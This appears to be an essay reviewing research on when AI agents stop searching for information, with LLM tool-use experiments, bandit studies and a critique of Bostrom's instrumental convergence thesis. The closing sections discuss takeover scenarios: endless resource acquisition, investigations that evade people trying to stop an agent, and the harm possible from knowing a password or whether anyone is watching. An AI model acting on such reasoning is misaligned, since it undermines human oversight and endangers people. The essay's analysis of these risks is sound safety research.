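An agent can reasonably use every available call when calls are free, provided it answers before the deadline. The version that deducts points for calls is therefore a fairer test of stopping. A correct answer earned 1 point and each call lost 0.05, so an agent that made two more calls after five useless results had to raise its chance of success by ten percentage points to break even. The three smallest models still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 did respond to the deduction, answering almost every question and slightly outscoring the enforced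 rule, but the timing of its answers had little to do with how long the tool had been failing.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

Some of these agents stopped too early. Qwen2.5-7B often gave up after a single useless result. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly in its reasoning mode, which makes it think at length before acting. It answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a permanently broken tool, compared with 11% without reasoning. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool recovered after two failures, so the 97% may partly reflect a tendency to quit early rather than an ability to recognize a bad source.

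Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a model trained to search with reinforcement learning. When its search tool was permanently broken, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it reached its limit on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a long run of failures than after a short one. If its training tasks never included a broken tool, this is another case of a learned stopping rule being applied to a task it doesn't suit.

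Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence. It answered 69 of 100 questions with the permanently broken tool, but it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcing the rule raised its success with the broken tool from 40% to 51%.

### Training an agent to stop

In these experiments, the tool could not provide useful information. Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, studied the more common case, in which the agent finds what it needs and has to recognize that it has. Their agents searched a software project's files to answer questions about how the project works, with a limit of 30 steps. Another language model scored the answers, which were explanations of a paragraph or more, against a reference.

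To find when an agent knew enough, Choi and colleagues stopped it after every step, then sampled and scored three answers. They call the earliest step with the highest average score the golden step. In one example, the answer after the third call scored higher than the agent's final answer 26 calls later. Average scores generally levelled off while many agents were still exploring.

The golden step is only a rough marker. If the true quality of the answers stops improving at step 5 and the agent continues to step 18, random variation could put the highest score at any of those 14 steps, on average at about step 11.5. The method would then count several useless calls as necessary. It also relies on hindsight, since an agent that checks one more file and finds nothing may still have been right to check.

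Choi and colleagues turned this measurement into a training method called Just-Enough Exploration Tuning (JET). They cut each training record off at its golden step, added a short passage explaining why the information was now sufficient, and trained the model to imitate the result. Errors on the passage where the model decides to answer counted five times as much as other errors. The records came from the model's own attempts and from 1,000 attempts by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives results on the first of their two benchmarks, which is scored out of 50.

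| Training | Qwen3-8B, calls | Qwen3-8B, score | Ministral-3-8B, calls | Ministral-3-8B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 35.8 |
| JET on the model's own attempts | 12.2 | 30.8 | 12.9 | 34.8 |
| Ordinary imitation of Claude | 22.7 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 35.1 |
| JET on Claude's attempts | 16.7 | 35.9 | 19.1 | 36.9 |
| JET on Claude's attempts, then on the model's own | 12.9 | 35.1 | 13.0 | 34.6 |

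Qwen3-8B made a third fewer calls with almost no loss in score, so about a third of its original exploration had not been improving its answers on average. Ministral made only 12% fewer calls and lost one point. When Choi and colleagues trained Ministral on its own attempts cut off halfway, regardless of the golden step, its calls fell by 54% and its score fell from 35.8 to 29.7, so at least some of the lost calls had been useful.

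Training a model on shorter attempts does not always teach it to stop. Ordinary training on Ministral's own attempts, cut off at the golden step but without the extra passage and weighting, left its number of calls almost unchanged. Training it on Claude's attempts, cut off the same way, led it to make 10% more calls than training on the full versions. The decision to answer is a small part of each attempt, so ordinary imitation gives it little weight.

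Choi and colleagues describe earlier methods with similar aims. AutoSearch and DAS also make the agent answer at intermediate steps and train it to stop as soon as its answer is correct. They require questions with short answers that are either right or wrong, and their agents average fewer than five calls per question. Other methods, such as OTC, use reinforcement learning to reduce the number of calls without giving the agent a signal for the step at which it knew enough.

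A separate model can also decide when the agent should stop. After each step, Choi and colleagues had a stronger model read everything the agent had found and judge whether it was enough. With the Qwen3-8B agent trained to imitate Claude, this halved the number of calls but lowered the score from 37.1 to 34.5, so even a strong model can end a search too soon.

### Too little exploration

In bandit problems, language models more often explore too little than too much. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) looked for ways in which language models fail to explore when they receive no extra training. *DORA Explorer* (2026) follows their setup, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) adapts the prompt that worked best for Krishnamurthy and colleagues and varies only the names of the arms and the size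 of the rewards.

When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same regret as the UCB1 algorithm. Qwen3-32B came close, and OLMo-3.1-32B did much worse. The researchers then named the worst arm "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". In a clothing recommendation task, OLMo now chose the worst arm every time, which gave it the maximum possible regret. Each of the three arms gave a fixed reward, so trying each one once would have revealed the best. These labels misled Gemini far less than OLMo, but labels that drew on Gemini's knowledge of clothing misled it more than these did.

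*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes agents that chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a job. They typically committed to one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, and in many runs they had picked the worse one. An ideal learner can also settle on the worse option through bad luck, but the UCB algorithm mostly chose the better agent in the same test. Adding randomness to a model's choices doesn't seem to fix the early commitment. In a two-armed bandit, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that it changed how the behaviour looked but not the underlying strategy.

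More capable models have similar trouble in larger tasks. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the highest value in a hidden structure. In one task, the structure is a tree where some branches start well and stall, while others start badly and end with the best values. Only the best value found counts, so there is no reason to stop before the queries run out. With 36 queries, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum, compared with 94% for a simple method that chooses at random but favours promising branches. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% and the simple method 97%. GPT-5 used its queries, but too many of them went to poor branches.

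Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, choose successive batches of chemistry and biology experiments, with outcomes taken from existing data. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, yet they chose experiments similar to those they had already seen and avoided uncertain options more than any of the statistical methods did. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped only partly. When the researchers removed the record of earlier results from the prompt, the models explored again.

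Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a more recent model, can also give up too soon. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game in which players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. After several failures, one Opus 5 run concluded that higher-value gems were impossible and kept repeating recipes it knew. This is a single run, but like the agents that quit early with the broken search tool, it took a few failures as proof that there was nothing to find.

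### Why agents stop at the wrong point

One possible cause of over-searching is imitation. Developers often train agents on records of stronger models, and these records can include unnecessary steps. Choi and colleagues tested this directly in JET by measuring the same models before and after imitation. Copying Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised Qwen3-8B's calls by 25% and Ministral's by 61%. Some of the extra calls were useful, since Qwen3-8B's score also rose by six points, but Claude's own records also showed exploration continuing after scores had levelled off. Imitation can't fully explain over-searching, because Qwen3-8B was already making many unnecessary calls before this training.

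Xie and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is training that rewards a correct final answer regardless of how many calls the model made. They didn't test this by training models with and without a penalty for each call. Search-R1's result is consistent with the suggestion, but it is a single case with no matching model for comparison. The closest controlled evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' small transformers, which learned to stop at nearly the right point when each call reduced their reward. Zhang and colleagues' smallest models responded poorly to a penalty stated in the prompt, but this doesn't rule out the cause, because stating a penalty is a weaker intervention than applying it in training.

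Of the possible explanations for why agents stop badly, the broken-tool experiment most weakens the idea that they misjudge how much they know. The agents recognised useless results almost perfectly and still didn't act on them. Zhang and colleagues also asked three of the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. When the models' own estimates favoured answering, Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 opportunities and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Better estimates wouldn't have helped much, because the agents seldom acted on the ones they had.

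A further experiment suggests that interpreting evidence and choosing what evidence to gather are separate skills. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models press buttons to find which of four was biased towards red. The number of presses was fixed, so the task doesn't test stopping. Extended reasoning made several models at least as good as people at drawing conclusions from what they had seen, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

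The remaining explanation is that agents treat a limit as an amount to use up. Doubling the limit tests this, and the results strongly support it for the three smallest models. But Qwen3-32B's answers moved by only about one step, though it made 46% more calls. JET includes a similar comparison, in which the prompt included a budget of 29 calls and a running count. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 18.1 calls to 26.1, while Ministral's barely changed. Choi and colleagues attribute the rise to Qwen3-8B following a guideline in that prompt to explore broadly, so the budget itself may not have caused it.

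Over-searching and under-exploring could share a cause, which is that a model tends to continue what its record shows it doing. An agent with a search tool usually starts by searching, so this tendency would make it search too long. A bandit player that has found a decent arm is already exploiting it, so the same tendency would make it explore too little. Two findings fit this idea. Akke and colleagues' models explored again when their record was gone, and JafariRaviz and colleagues improved results by splitting a fixed number of queries among independent attempts, although they proved that an optimal agent couldn't gain from this. The idea remains a conjecture, and the models that abandoned the search tool after one failure don't fit it.

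When a model stops searching depends at least partly on its training, as it did for the small networks. Training with JET made models search less. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on bandits and noughts and crosses to make models explore more and act more consistently on what they knew.

The behavior of the strongest models is less clear, because the experiments that best separate the causes mainly used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. JET tested two 8-billion-parameter models, and Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in only a few conditions. These papers used newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol, only to label data or grade answers.

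Some evidence suggests that stronger models over-search less. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to work out which item a person was referring to in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, averaged 0.25 excess tool calls. But it explored more conservatively than Gemini 3 Flash, which made it slightly less accurate overall, and it never came across the right item in 28% of cases.

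## Whether stopping refutes an unbounded drive for information

Small networks trained on mazes and bandits mostly stopped exploring once they knew enough, while language models often searched for too long or gave up too soon. The small networks' behavior may be evidence that capable agents won't seek information without limit, but an agent with a different goal might have a reason to keep looking forever. That depends mainly on whether looking requires the agent to give up anything it cares about.

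### When information has no more uses

Information that can't change an agent's choices is worth nothing to it, as the photographer's forecast showed. Bostrom agrees in a note to his 2012 paper and gives the sea squirt as an example. The larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for good. Once attached, it has less need to process information, so it digests part of its own brain.

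An agent with a fixed task should end up in much the same position. If its drive for information comes from the information's usefulness, the drive should end when more information is no longer useful.

The trained agents in the mazes and grids behaved this way. The network in Lidayan and colleagues' bandit also explored less as it improved. This is especially relevant to claims about capable agents, because if competence increased the drive for information, further training should have made the network explore more.

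If an agent stops seeking information once its uncertainty is resolved, that is good evidence against the idea that rewarding an agent for finding things out gives it an endless drive to do so. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of goals and situations but not all of them. Sharadin (2024) observes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that producing one harmless goal therefore doesn't refute the thesis. Bostrom also limits his strongest claim about improving one's own mind to an agent that has "fairly unbounded" goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*).

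Further exploration also reduced the trained agents' reward, which gave them a reason to stop that other agents may lack. Bostrom's best-known example has no such penalty.

### An agent that can never be sure

Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, he writes, it could use extra resources to verify that it had 32 paperclips that met the specifications, and to correct any mistake. It could then test them again and again. He accepts that the benefit of each further test would diminish steeply, but writes that the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility".

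Bostrom develops the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one version, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*, an agent wants only ten paperclips but always gains more by becoming surer that it has them than by doing nothing. The guide lists this under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at our expense.

Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips. Each check catches an existing fault 90% of the time, independently of earlier checks, and the agent can then fix it. The first check is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault falls to about 0.1%. Each further check is therefore worth about a tenth as much as the one before, but never zero. If checks have no downside, Bostrom is right that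 the agent always gains by making another.

If each check costs something, the agent stops when the next one is worth less than its cost.

| Cost of a check, relative to the value of success | Clean checks before the agent stops | Chance of a hidden fault when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1 | About 1 in a thousand |
| One millionth | 4 | About 1 in a million |
| One trillionth | 10 | About 1 in a trillion |
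| Nothing | Never stops | Shrinks towards zero |

This is the same comparison as in the example with *N* turns left, where each probe used up a turn. The paperclip agent has no other use for its turns once the paperclips exist, so using one up loses nothing. Making the loss per check a billion times smaller, from a thousandth to a trillionth, adds only nine checks. The argument for endless checking therefore requires the loss to be exactly zero. Bostrom includes this condition, saying that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

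It is hard to say how often checking would have no downside at all. Handling the paperclips might bend one. If each check has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the batch, the agent stops after seven checks, though it might then look for a gentler way to check. A second goal would also give the agent a reason to stop, because it could use the same time and materials for that goal. But if the second goal is to make as many staples as possible, the agent will stop checking and make staples endlessly, so ending its search for information does not necessarily make it harmless.

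Uncertainty alone also doesn't make checking worthwhile. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent's camera has a defect that hides faulty paperclips. More checks with the same camera can't reduce this doubt, and after about ten clean checks they are worth almost nothing. The agent would need a different instrument to learn more. That need is how a doubt about 32 paperclips could lead the agent to build laboratories, and this part of Bostrom's argument should worry us. *Superintelligence* adds that the agent might have hallucinated the paperclips or have false memories of making them. If nothing the agent could observe would distinguish this from success, the doubt never goes away, but the agent has no reason to investigate it.

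An agent that wants *at least* 32 paperclips could also make a few spares, which might protect it better than another count, depending on what could have gone wrong. It would then have an endless reason to produce paperclips, but not necessarily an endless reason to seek information.

The argument fits an agent that calculates expected utilities better than one that learned its behaviour from training. In this example, a fifth check would find a fault in fewer than one task in a million, so training would need more than a million tasks, on average, for a fifth check to help even once. In practice, then, an agent can't learn from training that the fifth check is useful. If checks were free in training, it can't learn to avoid the fifth check either, so whether it makes one depends on habits it formed for other reasons. Even an agent that calculates may lack the necessary precision. A program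 that stored its chance of success as an ordinary 64-bit number would round it to exactly 1 after fifteen clean checks, and would then calculate no benefit from a sixteenth. Storing the chance of failure instead would avoid this.

### Goals that satiate and goals that don't

An agent can search endlessly even if its goal is not ambitious. The table sorts goals by what happens to the value of further information.

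| Kind of goal | Example | When the agent stops gathering information |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with a cost for each step | Reach the goal in a maze, with a penalty per step | When the remaining doubt no longer justifies another step |
| Bounded, with a deadline | Have 32 paperclips ready at noon | At noon, for practical purposes |
| Bounded, with free checks and no deadline | Have 32 paperclips | Never |
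| Open-ended total | Make as many paperclips as possible | Later, the longer it expects to operate |
| Upkeep in a changing world | Keep 32 paperclips in stock | Never, but it may check only occasionally |
| Knowledge for its own sake | Learn as many facts as possible | When there is nothing left that it can learn |

A deadline helps limit information-seeking because no correction can matter after it has passed. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. After the delivery, though, an agent with no other goal could keep checking that it had brought the right milk. A goal of delivering the milk "within ten minutes" would give it a reason to stop, but "as soon as possible" does not.

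A deadline doesn't restrain the agent before it passes, and a powerful agent might do a great deal of checking in ten minutes. The agent might also doubt its clock. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the clock is fast and some time remains, a check with no penalty still has some value. To guarantee that such an agent stops, designers would need to penalize checking as well as set a deadline.

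An agent with an open-ended goal wants far more paperclips than the agent that wanted 32, but it is much less interested in checking any particular batch because it has better uses for its time. Suppose its factory can stop production for a day to do research. The first day permanently raises output by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5% and so on. Another day of research is worthwhile if its percentage gain, added up over the remaining days, exceeds one day's output. With 1,000 days ahead, the agent should do seven days of research, and with a million it should do 17. If its lifetime is endless and it doesn't discount the future, it will always want more information, but it will spend a shrinking share of its time getting it.

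Upkeep goals never end, because the world can undo what the agent has done. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that someone takes the 32 paperclips. Each day without them loses 1, and each check costs 0.05. If the agent checks every *T* days, its average daily loss is about

$$\frac{0.05}{T}+\frac{0.001\,T}{2},$$

which is smallest when *T* = 10. The agent should therefore check about every ten days for as long as it operates. If checks were free, it should watch the paperclips constantly.

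Ordinary requests fall into different rows of the table. Asking an assistant a question gives it a bounded goal, and asking it to keep a website running gives it an upkeep goal. The same assistant might be right to stop promptly on the first request and to monitor the website indefinitely.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Critics of instrumental convergence have mostly written about resources, power and survival, but several of their arguments also apply to information. Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from saying something would be useful to an agent to saying the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also separates these claims. For information, the same distinction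 separates Good's theorem, which covers free evidence, from the problem an agent faces when gathering evidence uses time or other resources.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He treats those desires as a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Her random desires may rate a single outcome very high or very low, but when an act has many possible outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to average out, so the act is less often the best available. Gallow infers that Sia may be less inclined to improve her own mind, since she can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

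We can learn little about probes from one-off choices, because a probe is useful only if a later choice can depend on it. Gallow's results on sequences of choices are more relevant. In one of his examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would take the first prize only if it beat all the later ones. More generally, Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. Gallow warns that this differs from a bias towards staying alive. Sia is also likely to play Russian roulette if her only alternative is a safe option that ends the game, since each round she survives gives her another choice.

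Gallow's assumptions can be extended to information, though he doesn't do this himself. Suppose Sia can choose between two acts immediately, or first look at a free signal with two equally likely results. Each combination of looking or not, signal result and act leads to a different outcome, and its value to her is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Because looking lets her choose the better act for each result, she prefers to look about 58% of the time. With three acts and three results, this rises to about 72%, and with ten of each it is over 99.9%. Random desires can therefore make a preference for free information very likely.

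This result may not carry over to real agents. Gallow's assumptions make every difference between outcomes matter to Sia, so almost any fact could change what she wants to do. An agent that cares only about paperclips is indifferent to most facts about the world. The calculation also leaves out any systematic downside to looking. It supports the claim that capable agents will often take information that is free and relevant to their choices, which Good's theorem already led us to expect.

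Sia can also have reasons to avoid information. She might prefer not to know the future. In another example, she wants only paperclips but still gives some up to avoid information. Someone has analysed her program and predicted whether she will hand over one paperclip at the end of the game. If they predicted she would, she has already received 100 paperclips. Before the final choice, she can give up 90 to avoid learning the prediction.

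If she learns the prediction, handing over a paperclip can only leave her with one fewer, so she will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she will end with nothing. If she doesn't learn it, and she chooses the act that would be the best news about her situation, she will hand over the paperclip, because that is strong evidence that she received the 100. She ends with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. Paying 90 to stay ignorant is therefore better for her than learning the prediction for free. If she could commit to handing over the paperclip whatever she learned, she could keep the 90 and end with 99.

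The example is consistent with Bostrom's warning that the standard model of the value of information assumes "that agents are not transparent to other agents". Software that its developers can inspect and test may well violate that assumption. Such an agent wouldn't necessarily avoid information in general, but we can't assume that more information always helps it.

Sharadin's objection concerns what it means for an action to promote a goal. On the most natural view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and Sharadin argues that this must mean more likely than under some particular alternative. He imagines a man called Brett, for whom cooking and eating people would promote almost any goal better than cooking and eating poison would. This should worry us only if those are likely to be Brett's only options. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources would serve almost any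 goal better than acquiring none, but often no better than acquiring a moderate amount. For example, Sharadin is just as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum right now with $1 as with $1 million.

An agent may have reason to learn something without having reason to learn everything it can. The maze agent needs to know where the goal is, and a full map would not help it any more than that.

Bostrom's paperclip agent is a problem for this argument because Sharadin's account counts any increase in the probability of success as promotion, however small. With a million dollars and some spare time, Sharadin could hire a laboratory to confirm that the gum was gum. His example avoids this because he wants the gum "right now", which acts as a deadline. If the agent has unlimited time, extreme resources promote the goal, though only very slightly. Sharadin thinks the reasons to acquire them will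 usually be extremely weak. A very weak reason determines what the agent does only when it has no stronger reason to do something else, so the disagreement depends on whether the agent gives up anything by checking.

Sharadin also considers an account in which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the agent wants. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips and the agent already has them, a thousand checks bring the world no closer to that goal, so a check helps only if it leads the agent to fix something. But philosophers who hold this view usually accept that raising the probability of success also counts as promoting a goal, in which case Bostrom's argument applies again.

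For open-ended goals, Sharadin grants that extreme resources may be more useful to have than moderate ones, but replies that acquiring them is harder and can fail in its own ways, some of them devastating. Large investigations can have similar drawbacks, since they take time and may alert people who would try to stop the agent. These drawbacks may matter less for a more capable agent, which might investigate quickly and without attracting attention. Gallow objects to assuming that drawbacks shrink as intelligence grows, because a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what that will be.

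These criticisms weaken the inference from "information is useful" to "capable agents will seek it without limit", but they don't show that such agents will be satisfied with little information. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say the exact strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation. Other criticisms concern different parts of the thesis. For example, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes that rational agents must preserve their goals.

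### What stopping leaves open

Even when an agent has satiated on one task, its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave on the next. In most of the meta-RL experiments, the researchers reset the agent's memory between tasks, so nothing it learned in one task could help it in another. Suppose instead that an agent keeps its memory, and that a probe lowers its reward by 1 and reveals something useless for the present task, but with a 1% chance of adding 5 to its reward in each later task. If the agent expects ten more tasks, the probe's expected benefit is 0.5 and the agent should skip it. If it expects a thousand, the expected benefit is 50 and it should probe.

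The same stopping rule applies over the agent's whole lifetime instead of a single task. General knowledge also has diminishing returns, so the agent should eventually stop collecting it, but much later than the maze experiments would suggest. To learn whether trained agents behave this way, researchers would have to keep the agent's memory across a series of different tasks and offer it probes irrelevant to the current task.

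A stopping point learned in short episodes may also be wrong in long ones. Lange and Sprekeler's agents did worse when their lifetime was longer or shorter than in training, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show whether an agent will explore too much. Exploring more can also be ideal over a longer lifetime. The language models that searched until their limit, and used the extra calls when Zhang and colleagues doubled it, are more worrying because they gave little sign of having a stopping point of their own.

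But using every allowed call differs from trying to get more. Those models had no way to get more calls, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have tried. An agent with an unbounded drive should be willing to give something up for extra calls, even after it has what it needs. Researchers could test this by offering the agent extra calls in exchange for something it values, once it has the answer. An agent that searches only from habit may use every call it has and still decline the offer.

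An agent can also do harm with very little information. In the eleven-arm bandit, one pull of the informative arm nearly doubled the available reward. A password is a few characters long, and whether anyone is watching is a yes-or-no fact. An agent that stopped looking after learning both would have satiated, but it might be far more dangerous than one that read encyclopedias all day. In such cases, how much the agent wants to know matters less than what it wants to know and what it can do with that information. Bostrom's 2012 paper cites his own typology of the harms that knowledge can cause.

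A limited appetite for information is still easier to manage. People can concentrate on protecting the few dangerous facts and supply the harmless ones directly. Sharadin suggests something similar for resources, where a guaranteed basic income would mean no agent had to choose between extreme resources and none. Supplying information works only as far as the agent trusts the supplier. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the supplier is mistaken or lying, it should check for itself whenever it would lose less than about a hundredth as much by checking as by being wrong.

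An agent that has stopped exploring may go on gathering other resources. The trained bandit player stopped probing after one pull and then collected reward until the game ended. Looking at a maze again reveals little, but a second tonne of steel makes as many paperclips as the first, so we have no reason to expect an agent that stops seeking information to stop acquiring steel too.

Discounting the future doesn't necessarily remove an agent's reason to gather more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that could send out one more von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, 100 million years from now. Today, the discounted value of both the resources the probe would collect and those spent sending it is almost nothing, so discounting doesn't change whether sending it will be worthwhile when the time comes. Expansion would also renew the agent's need for information, because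 each new place would be unfamiliar.

Satiation with information isn't evidence against endless acquisition, so the case against it has to rest on other arguments, such as Gallow's and Sharadin's. Cappelen and colleagues add that an AI might want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction, just as a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Bostrom himself lists reasons why even an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, including that it foresees no use for the technology or that developing it would take too many resources.
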